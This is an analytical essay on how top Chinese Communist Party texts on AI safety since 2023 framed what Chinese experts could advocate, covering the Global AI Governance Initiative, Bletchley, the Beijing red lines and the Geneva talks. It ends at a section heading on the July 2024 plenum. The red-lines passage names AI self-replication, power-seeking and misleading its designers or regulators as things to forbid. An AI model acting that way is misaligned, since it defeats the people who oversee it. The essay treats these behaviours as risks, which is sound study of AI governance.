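# Top-level Chinese Communist Party signals on AI safety since 2023, and what they let Chinese experts advocate

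## How the Party states its AI policy and how experts use its words

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) sets China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) largely through decisions, plans, speeches and news summaries of closed meetings, which officials, companies and scholars then study and quote. Since 2023, its top leaders have warned in several of these texts that AI carries serious risks. In October 2023, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for international rules. The Party's Central Committee included AI safety in a major decision in July 2024, the Politburo discussed AI in April 2025, and Xi addressed the subject again in speeches in 2026.

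Over the same years, Chinese scientists, think-tank analysts and former officials argued at home and abroad for more international cooperation on AI risk. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the leaders' statements gave these experts room to do so, and how far the statements limited them to approved terms. The available evidence is the wording of the statements, the rank of the texts they appear in, and the public record of what people proposed before and after.

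### Which texts carry the most authority

The report that the general secretary delivers to the Party Congress every five years outranks all other Party documents. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls it arguably the most authoritative document in the Chinese system. No Congress has met since October 2022, so the leadership's later texts on AI risk all belong to lower ranks. Those ranks are roughly as follows, from highest to lowest.

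| Text | Who drafts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | A team that the top leaders appoint and direct | All Party bodies and, through them, the government |
| Five-year plan | The Central Committee (proposals), then the government (full outline) | Ministries and local governments |
| Readout of a Politburo study session | Central Party offices prepare the session; the state news agency Xinhua publishes the summary | Nobody in law, but officials study it and ministries cite it |
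| Leader's speech on another occasion | Speechwriters | Nobody in law; its weight depends on the audience and on later adoption |
| Foreign ministry initiative | Diplomats, with other ministries | No Chinese agency; it addresses other governments |
| Regulator's framework | Standards experts under the regulator | Nobody, though companies and standards writers use it |

*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, explains that Party leaders give the most authority to texts they have agreed on together, which is why these are at the top of the table. Leaders name a drafting team and give it directions. The team researches and writes, leaders and other interested bodies send back comments, and the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, usually approves the result. For a decision, the roughly 200 full members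 of the Central Committee then adopt the text at a plenum, their periodic full meeting. Party media reported that the 2013 decision on economic reform took 200 days to draft and that Xi revised it repeatedly.

A Politburo study session is a smaller meeting. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, describes a two-hour session with about 80 minutes of expert lecture, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and a ten-minute summary by the general secretary. The Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the lecture's topic and content, and presumably vets the lecturer. Xinhua then publishes a readout that includes the topic, the lecturer and selected closing remarks, but not the discussion. The full speech may appear years later, as when Xi's remarks to a November 2015 session came out in August 2020.

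Analysts differ on what the sessions are for. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes them as a way to gather expert views and align the Party's position, while Gore thinks that under Xi they have become more about signalling than learning. Either way, officials act on them. Xi spoke about blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, at a session in October 2019. Hart found in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (2021) that the industry ministry and the internet regulator cited the speech in joint guidance in June 2021.

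The rank of Xi's other speeches is less settled. Party rules now require drafters to check policy documents against authoritative positions, which include Xi's speeches, so even one speech has some force. Chinese officials still learn more from a speech to the Politburo or the Central Committee than from one to foreign guests.

Diplomatic initiatives are written for foreign audiences. The Global AI Governance Initiative gave other governments a position to respond to but gave no Chinese ministry a task. Parton (2022), in *China watching in the 'New Era'*, advises treating government white papers as a guide to Party thinking, or at least to what the Party would like outsiders to think. The same advice fits diplomatic initiatives.

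The most detailed text on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is at the bottom of the table. TC260, a standards committee that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the first version in September 2024. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, class it as non-binding guidance, but it lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control among the risks of AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treat the second version, issued in September 2025, as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks.

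A document's rank also does not determine its legal force. The CAC's August 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI rank far below a Central Committee decision, but they require companies to register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release. The CAC is also a Party office under a second name, as CSIS notes, so Party signals and state regulation are less separate than the table suggests.

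### Set phrases, and why scholars quote them

Much of the meaning in these texts lies in set phrases (*tifa*). Officials and scholars repeat these official wordings, so readers take a change in wording as a change in policy. Wang identifies four features of a set phrase. It expresses a political judgement, so officials repeat it word for word. It comes from a leader or body with the authority to issue it. The Party distributes it through its own organs. It often joins two aims that seem to conflict.

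The phrase "integrated approach to development and security" has all four, and its history shows how slowly a leader's wording can become the Party's. The Party had put economic development first for years when Xi began trying phrases in 2014 that gave security equal weight. Other leaders did not take them up, and collective documents of 2015 and 2016 still put development first. A plenum endorsed the new phrase only in 2020. Wang counted 40 references to it in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. Wang stresses that nobody could have confidently identified the resistance in 2014, because the other leaders' silence became noticeable only after it ended. The same caution applies to any new phrase about AI. Wang also warns against counting how often a word occurs in a single speech, and admits to having misread set phrases before.

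Repeating a leader's phrase is an expected show of loyalty. A local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, whom Wang quotes, that a work report is not good if it fails to mention the projects handed down from above. Scientists follow the custom too. The computer-vision researcher Tan Tieniu opened a lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, with the importance Xi attached to innovation and AI.

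The custom is useful to anyone with a proposal, since they can present an idea that starts from the general secretary's words as a way of carrying them out. Zhang and colleagues, for example, start from Xi's April 2025 request for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. They note that China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency handling into four phases, and they fit "frontier safety policies" into the first two, prevention and early warning. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to apply specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require these policies from developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

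Xi's reported remarks do not mention thresholds or capability tests, and the authors concede that current Chinese rules mainly address content and ordinary security harms. Some of the authors work at Western universities, and they wrote in English for an international conference. The paper therefore shows how much argument experts can build on a set phrase, but it is weaker evidence of what a ministry in Beijing would accept.

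Chinese leaders leave some directives ambiguous on purpose, according to Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University. Ang divides central directives into three kinds: those that clearly authorise, those that clearly forbid, and those that are ambiguous about what officials may do. Ang rejects the common view that Beijing simply issues vague slogans and lets others work out the details. Of 4,923 directives that the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Committee's General Office issued between 1978 and 2017, 34 per cent were mostly clear, whether authorising or forbidding, and 23 per cent were ambiguous. The rest were routine. In new industries, including AI, the ambiguous share was 59 per cent.

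*CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which Ang co-wrote, extended the work to 337,038 laws, regulations and ministerial rules from 1949 to March 2023. It added two categories, one for orders that apply pressure and one for orders that tell officials to proceed flexibly, by experiment or local adaptation. Three trained coders labelled about 6,000 paragraphs, and a language model trained on their labels classified the rest. In science and technology innovation, flexible wording made up 91 per cent of the signals.

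That result is consistent with the idea that Chinese technology policy leaves people room to experiment, but it does not directly cover scholars. The coders counted only instructions to state bodies, and an official's permission to experiment in a pilot zone is quite different from a professor's freedom to propose a treaty. The collection also leaves out leaders' speeches and ends before the first of the texts on AI risk. The model made most of its errors in telling flexible wording from ambiguous wording, which is the distinction that matters most here.

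### "Anquan" and "controllable"

Two words in the AI texts are ambiguous, which affects how experts can use them. The first is *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet in Shanghai, explains that it covers human control over AI, the policing of content, and the cybersecurity of AI systems. The same word is the "security" in "development and security". A scientist worried about uncontrollable systems and a censor worried about subversive chatbots can therefore both accurately say that they work on AI *anquan*.

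Foreign readers disagree about how broadly to interpret *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, argues that the loose term has begun to take in international concerns, including existential risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports his argument but urges caution, because an apparent match in English may hide a different meaning in Chinese. Both can be right about different texts. The wider reading is justified for the TC260 framework, which explicitly names loss of control. When *anquan* appears alone in a leader's speech, readers have to judge its meaning from the surrounding sentences.

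"Controllable" (*kekong*) can mean at least four things: that humans can direct and stop a system, that its output stays within political limits, that it is secure against attack, or that China does not depend on foreigners for it. The last sense usually appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". CSET's translation *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) shows that in April 2025 Xi used this phrase for chips and basic software, and "controllable" alone for AI as a whole. An expert can therefore fairly quote "controllable" in support of international work on loss of control, and an industrial planner can fairly quote it in support of buying Chinese chips.

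### The 2018 study session as a baseline

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, and the readout is the natural baseline for the Party's statements since 2023. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the national AI plan, gave the lecture. Xi's remarks, translated in full in *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, are overwhelmingly about development. Xi called AI a strategic technology that would help China gain the initiative in global competition, asked for breakthroughs in core technologies that China would control, and discussed uses in industry, medicine, schools, city management and public security.

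Near the end, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical principles. Other translators render the Chinese phrase, *anquan, kekao, kekong*, as "safe, reliable and controllable". DigiChina's editor later commented that no English translation of *anquan* is perfect and that the right choice depends on context. In 2018 the phrase appeared next to a mention of national security, which favours "secure".

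The leadership was already asking for controllable AI in 2018, five years before the Global AI Governance Initiative, so the phrase alone does not count as a new opening when it appears in later texts. The 2018 readout does not mention international cooperation against AI risk, and other countries appear in it mainly as competitors. This omission did not amount to a ban, since the 2017 national AI plan had included international cooperation among its goals, as the researcher Kevin Neville recalls in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists on the 2025 session. But an expert who wanted to argue for joint work on safety in 2018 would have found little in the Politburo's own words to quote.

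### The experts and their channels

The people who quote these texts fall into several overlapping groups. University scientists have the most prestige, and the best known is Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. Another, Zeng Yi of Renmin University, also leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A second group studies government and advises it, and includes Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. A few academics address the Politburo, though Gore's figures suggest that this channel narrowed under Xi. Scholars gave all the lectures in Hu Jintao's first term as Party leader, while Xi invited 35 speakers from outside academia in his own first term.

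Think-tank analysts work closer to the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a government-affiliated research institute. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) works on foreign policy, and its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Former diplomats such as Fu bring contacts and a sense of official limits, and they can say things abroad that serving officials cannot. In March 2025, CISS published *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, which suggests how much trouble the vocabulary causes.

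Concordia AI is harder to classify. It is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and in July 2025 it published a risk management framework for frontier AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also writes an English newsletter that many foreigners rely on for news of Chinese policy. *AI Safety in China #20* picked out new phrases in the 2025 readout as signs of greater official concern. This close reading is valuable, but Concordia AI has a stake in the conclusion, since its work is easier when the leadership worries about AI risk.

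Companies also take part. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Baidu contributed alongside academics to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Much of the contact with foreigners happens in Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials of different countries, as opposed to Track I talks between governments. Track II participants can test an idea without committing anyone to it, and a government can later adopt or disown it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of such meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, issued a joint statement in Venice in September 2024. Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and former technology executive, signed a call that month for governments to prepare for AI emergencies. A Chinese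 signature on such a statement suggests that the authorities tolerated it, but doesn't make it government policy.

### How to tell whether a text widened or bounded advocacy

A policy text widened what experts could advocate if they could afterwards argue publicly for something they had previously avoided or had argued for at greater risk. It limited their advocacy if they kept to its terms and dropped proposals that went further. A text can do both, such as by making "loss of control" a respectable topic while establishing the United Nations as the place to discuss it.

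The first test of a Party text's influence is whether experts made the same proposal before it appeared. Emergency preparedness is a good test case. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, found similar mechanisms in Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021. The scientists' call came in September 2024, followed by a TC260 draft on emergency response in December 2024 and a revised national emergency plan that covers AI in February 2025. Xi did not speak to the Politburo until April 2025, so his words cannot have created the proposal, though they may have raised its standing.

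Officials and scholars are supposed to cite the leader, so later citations of his phrase are common and easy to overrate. A citation is informative when an author uses the phrase to support something specific that the leader did not mention, as Zhang and colleagues did.

When officials adopt experts' language, that is stronger evidence that the experts had influence, but shared wording can mislead. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in the same forum that Xi took the description of AI as a "global public good" from the Venice statement. But the Chinese phrase, which CSET translates as "international public good", was already in the 2022 Party Congress report, where Xi applied it to the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Xi is at least as likely to have taken it from this older diplomatic language.

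A public rebuke would be the clearest sign of a limit on what experts can advocate, but the absence of one proves little. People who expect trouble keep quiet, and legal limits on foreign contacts give them reason to. The Party also keeps much of its policy debate in internal channels, where, as Wang describes, members can dispute ideas. An expert may have argued for a bold proposal there, successfully or not, without leaving any trace that a foreign reader could find.

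Even a clear change in what experts say may have a cause other than Party signals. Experts also change their minds in response to new models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released models in December 2024 and January 2025, only months before the second Politburo session on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits two foreign events with making AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China: the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a public statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. In its account, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts built a body after the summit that could talk to foreign AI safety institutes and still fit domestic politics.

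United States controls on chip exports strengthen the case for AI that is "controllable" in the sense of not depending on foreign suppliers. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the DigiChina forum, reads Xi's demand for Chinese chips and software as a direct response to these controls. An American retreat from international bodies, however, gives Chinese diplomats a reason to talk about cooperation whatever they think of the risks. When a Party text, a new model and a foreign summit fall within a few months of one another, the best clues to what prompted an expert's argument are often which of them the expert cites and whether the argument's key terms were in use before the Party text came out.

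## The Global AI Governance Initiative and its first months, 2023 to mid-2024

### What Chinese experts had already said

Chinese scientists warned publicly about extreme AI risks months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. Several signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The South China Morning Post interviewed some of them for a report that Communications Today also ran as *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*. Zhang Yizhe of the Nanjing University of Science and Technology disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for a better way to coordinate the big companies' work. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to advanced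 AI, reports in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that Zeng Yi, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed.

Zeng and his colleagues then surveyed 566 people across China about the letter. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reported that 27 per cent supported the pause and another 6 per cent wanted to pause work on all large models. About 31 per cent opposed a pause and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect. But 91 per cent wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models that serve society. The survey was an anonymous online questionnaire, so it cannot represent Chinese opinion, but it suggests that regulation was a much easier cause to promote than a halt. State newspapers also ran opinion pieces on the letter, including China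 Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) and, in Science and Technology Daily, Gong's *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (2023).

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named the three Chinese researchers who backed it as Zeng and two from Tsinghua University, Xianyuan Zhan and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

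Zeng's most prominent platform was the United Nations (UN) Security Council, which held its first debate on AI on 18 July. The Council's verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that he presented his remarks as a personal view. He said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that nobody had given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect people. He proposed a Council working group on AI and asked that the UN take the central role in a governance framework. According to a note under the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, printed his text the next day. Its editors probably would not have printed it if extinction risk had been a forbidden subject.

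China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke later in the same meeting, three months before Xi's announcement. He backed a central coordinating role for the UN and warned that terrorists might misuse AI. He also called for human control over AI and, in remarks that MIRI quotes, wanted to ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments".

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety took place in the same month as the announcement. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the joint statement on 31 October in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang also signed it. The scientists asked governments to register all models above a certain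 level of capability, require independent audits, and define "red lines" that would force immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In English, they called AI safety a "global public good", a year before the Venice statement to which Singer traced Xi's use of a similar phrase. The Chinese version used a term closer to "common interest".

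Also in October, the Chinese scholars Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi joined foreign colleagues in writing "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which warned of an irreversible loss of human control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, Xue and Gao sat on the science ministry's expert committee for AI governance, so people with official advisory posts were willing to sign such a text.

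*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects such warnings, mostly from Chinese-language sources. Many come from speeches to purely Chinese audiences, which suggests that they were not meant only for foreigners. Concordia AI's October 2023 survey, summarised in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, dates the first warnings from leading experts to about 2016. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2023 speakers at two major Beijing conferences were discussing it in depth.

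### The Politburo's sentence on general AI

The leadership first commented on general artificial intelligence at a Politburo meeting on the economy, whose readout Xinhua published on 28 April 2023. In the readout's one sentence on AI, as translated in Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing general artificial intelligence, to build an "innovation ecosystem" for it, and to attach importance to preventing risks.

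Jiang and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that no earlier Politburo statement had mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. "AGI" may be too strong a translation. Heide notes that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover the chatbots of the time. The state-run Economic Daily defined the term as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn, which fits either meaning.

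The sentence put development first and did not specify the risks. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued two plans, mainly about computing power, data and algorithms. In them, the city also provided for independent bodies to design model evaluations and expressed interest in "intent alignment", the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In this case, a brief national signal allowed local officials to include a specialist safety topic in an industrial plan.

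Xi chaired a Party meeting on national security on 30 May 2023, the same day the extinction statement appeared. The participants warned of AI risks and called for stronger security measures. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) reports that they discussed "political security", the Party's term for protecting its own rule. *Anquan* (safety or security) here probably referred more to subversion than to AI escaping human control. The shared date is not evidence that the scientists influenced the meeting.

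### The Initiative's eleven points

Xi announced the Initiative in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven unnumbered points. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each point meant for anyone who wanted international cooperation on AI risk.

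| Point | Main content | Effect on the case for risk cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People-centred AI that serves human wellbeing, the climate and biodiversity | Little |
| 2 | Respect for the sovereignty and laws of countries that receive AI products; no use of AI to manipulate opinion or interfere abroad | Limits it |
| 3 | Joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals; prudence in military AI | Supports it |
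| 4 | Equal rights to develop and use AI; open-source sharing; opposition to exclusive groups and technology barriers | Limits it |
| 5 | Testing by risk level; explainable, traceable AI that always remains under human control | Supports it |
| 6 | Laws on privacy and data security | Little |
| 7 | Fairness and non-discrimination | Little |
| 8 | Ethics guidelines, reviews and accountability | Some support |
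| 9 | Risk assessment and shared best practices, through gradual consensus that respects national differences | Both |
| 10 | Technologies to prevent AI risks | Supports it |
| 11 | A stronger voice for developing countries; discussion within the UN of an international institution for AI | Both |

The clause on human control was the most useful one for scientists who worried about advanced AI, and it came from people like them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the same demand to ethical norms that a science ministry advisory body, chaired by Xue Lan, published in 2021. Two years later, the body's wording was in an initiative that carried Xi's name.

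The Initiative's clause on testing did not specify what to test for, so a scientist could cite it in favour of testing whether models help with biological weapons, and a regulator could cite it in favour of testing for political content. A week before the Initiative, on 11 October, TC260 had released a draft security standard for generative AI that listed 31 risks in five groups: politically unacceptable content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular services. Developers would have to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent would have to pass. Concordia AI observes that the draft did not deal with frontier risks.

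The Initiative supported "discussions" about creating a body but did not propose one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already welcomed calls for a UN agency for AI in the July debate. The preamble was more helpful in practice because it invited research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, as well as governments and companies, to take part in governing AI. A scholar invited to a foreign meeting could cite that passage.

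Most of the limits are in the fourth point. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, a proposal to cap model size or restrict advanced training to a few licensed companies needs special justification. The opposition to "exclusive groups" counts against joining safety arrangements that the United States and its allies run among themselves. The support for open-source release conflicts with the Oxford scientists' request that governments register open-source copies of powerful models. The ninth point calls for a gradual process that depends on broad consensus and respects national differences, which gives reluctant governments many ways to slow it down.

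These clauses describe China's negotiating position and do not forbid scholars from proposing anything. But experts who advise the government or speak for it abroad have more reason to stay within that position than a computer scientist who signs an open letter. The text does not contain the terms "extinction", "catastrophic", "frontier" or "loss of control". It is milder than the ambassador's July speech, which had mentioned the stop button.

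The foreign ministry's summary of the initiative suggests which points its diplomats valued most. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) lists as "core components" the people-centred approach, equality and opposition to exclusive groups, testing by risk level, a UN-based institution, and help for developing countries. The spokesperson omitted the clauses on human control and terrorism but kept the word "controllable". China's UN ambassador, Zhang, later had the initiative's full text circulated to all UN members with his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, under agenda items that included the treaty banning biological weapons.

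### A day after new chip controls

The United States had tightened its export controls on 17 October, the day before Xi spoke. International Business Times reported that the new rules would restrict sales to China of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which Chinese companies used to train AI models. The Global Times article *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted Chinese openness with an American "blockade".

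The Initiative was probably not a reply to the chip rules of 17 October, because a text with eleven points, timed for a summit speech, was almost certainly ready before then. When its drafters condemned "unilateral coercive measures", they already had a year of earlier American controls to object to. The timing had more effect on how people used the text, which gave commentators in the state press a ready argument against Washington. The two Chinese specialists whom Global Times quoted spoke about shared technological progress and every country's right to help set the rules, and neither mentioned human control.

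The Initiative also came shortly before the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Britain had told the Security Council of its plans in July, so Chinese officials knew that other governments would soon discuss AI risk on terms China had not set. The Initiative gave the Chinese delegation its own text to bring.

### Bletchley and the Beijing red lines

In his speech at the opening session, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, cited the Initiative and called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more representation. He also offered to increase dialogue on AI safety "with all sides". Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and representatives of Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI also attended.

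China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the agreement to 1 November. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to support research on frontier AI safety. These terms go well beyond the Initiative, and China accepted them at a summit organised by a Western government outside the UN. Chinese experts who wanted to discuss catastrophic risk could now cite the Declaration as a commitment by their own government, which made it more useful to them than the Initiative for this purpose.

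Senior officials kept raising the subject in early 2024. In January, Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, answered a question about AI at Davos. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), he spoke of human control and of red lines that AI must not cross. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China's aims included human control, interpretability, risk assessment and an AI institution under the UN.

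Li used the term "red lines" three months after the Oxford scientists did. He may have taken it from them, but Chinese officials also use "red line" for subjects as different as farmland and Taiwan, so the shared wording is weak evidence that he did.

The scientists gave the term more exact content in March 2024, when the International Dialogue held its second meeting in Beijing. They agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

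- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* reports the researchers' warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and their comparison with Cold War cooperation. Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both signed. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own record, also lists Fu Ying among the Beijing signatories. Her signature matters because a former vice foreign minister has more to lose than a professor if she misjudges what the authorities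 will accept.

The meeting was unusual in focusing on frontier safety. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, and only two concentrated on that subject. Foreign policy and military specialists dominated most of the others. A few scientists could therefore speak very freely in Beijing about human extinction, while most of the people who handled relations with Washington were discussing other subjects.

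### The Geneva talks and why they stalled

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The Americans had pressed for the talks. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented the export controls and did not want to discuss safety during a technology race. He says they agreed once they saw that other countries expected the two leading powers to act and that talking had little downside for them.

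The American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, both governments reported a professional exchange about AI risks. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides announced no agreement.

A second round never took place. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a Fudan University paper by four Chinese scholars, links this to Donald Trump's return to the White House. Gewirtz agrees that the new administration had no interest, since Vice President JD Vance and others openly mocked the idea of AI safety. But Trump took office in January 2025, eight months after Geneva, so his return cannot explain why the two sides failed to meet again in 2024. The dispute over chips more likely explains that gap. China had put opposition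 to technology barriers into the Initiative itself, and its negotiators could not easily discuss safety separately from the chip controls. Some contact on AI continued, and in November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Geneva gave Chinese experts a useful precedent. Afterwards they could ask for official talks with the United States on AI risk to resume, whereas anyone who proposed such talks before the presidents met was asking for something new.

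### Two UN resolutions and the Shanghai Declaration

In the first half of 2024, China was active at the UN, the forum that the Initiative recommended. In March it joined more than 120 countries in sponsoring the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. Concordia AI notes that the text includes provisions on testing, reporting misuse and sharing information about risks, though much of it concerns development and the digital divide.

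China followed with its own resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain skills, infrastructure and access to the technology. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July, with more than 140 sponsors and American support. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which fits China's objections to export controls. Chinese diplomats had chosen development as the subject, so an expert who followed the Initiative and took a proposal on loss of control to the UN would have found them working mainly on development.

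Three days later, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. It repeated much of the Initiative's language, such as the wish for AI to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and the support for the UN as the main channel for governance. One section covered safety, but others covered development, public participation and quality of life.

Yao was much blunter at the same conference, saying that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves and that without action humanity would certainly be eliminated. Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese institutions also published a paper there on AI safety as a global public good, with Xue Lan as lead drafter. Neither man had to keep to the language of the official declaration, even at an event organised by the Chinese government.

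### New arguments or a new citation

Almost everything that Chinese experts proposed in the months after October 2023 already existed in some form. Zeng had asked for a UN framework and spoken of extinction in July 2023. The science ministry's advisers had written human control into their norms in 2021, and legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published a model AI law in August 2023. The Beijing red lines developed an idea from Oxford. The Initiative gave experts a safe citation for these arguments that officials would recognise.

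The Oxford scientists' statement came out thirteen days after Xi's speech and mentions neither the Initiative nor the UN. It called for limits on open-source models and an end to "reckless competition", and neither request fits easily with the fourth point. If the Initiative had narrowed what senior scientists could say, one would expect their statement to show it. The scientists did not call for the six-month pause that some Chinese researchers had backed in March, but neither did their Western co-signatories, so the change cannot be attributed to Beijing.

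A few arguments do seem to have grown out of the Initiative's text. Concordia AI, an outside group, took the clause on terrorists and criminal groups to mean that China might join a global system for sharing information about how terrorists could use AI. Nobody had announced such a plan, so the group was drawing a specific proposal from a general official phrase. The clause suited this purpose because governments that distrust each other still share an interest in stopping terrorists.

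The Initiative probably did not cause other developments that followed it after October 2023, although the timing suggests a link. By Concordia AI's count, Chinese researchers' output of papers on frontier AI safety rose from an average of six a month between April and October 2023 to nearly fifteen a month in the following half year. Such papers take months to prepare, and the spread of large language models gave researchers both a reason to write them and material to study. In November 2023, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warned that loss of control over large models could have catastrophic results, but work on that report must also have begun before Xi announced the Initiative.

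The Initiative did little to help advocates of stricter rules at home. In his March 2024 report to the national legislature, Li launched an "AI+" programme to spread the technology through the economy. The science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote that "development is the greatest security", though he also supported AI ethics and more international cooperation. Law professors continued to draft legislation. A group under Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a proposed AI law that March, and officials from the legislature, the CAC and two ministries attended a meeting about it. The expert drafts circulating that spring included extra supervision for the largest models and a provision on aligning AGI with human values. The drafters could quote Xi in support of human control, but only from a text that China had addressed to other governments. The Central Committee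 gave Chinese ministries no comparable instruction until the Third Plenum in July.

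## The Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision, July 2024

### A twelve-character clause

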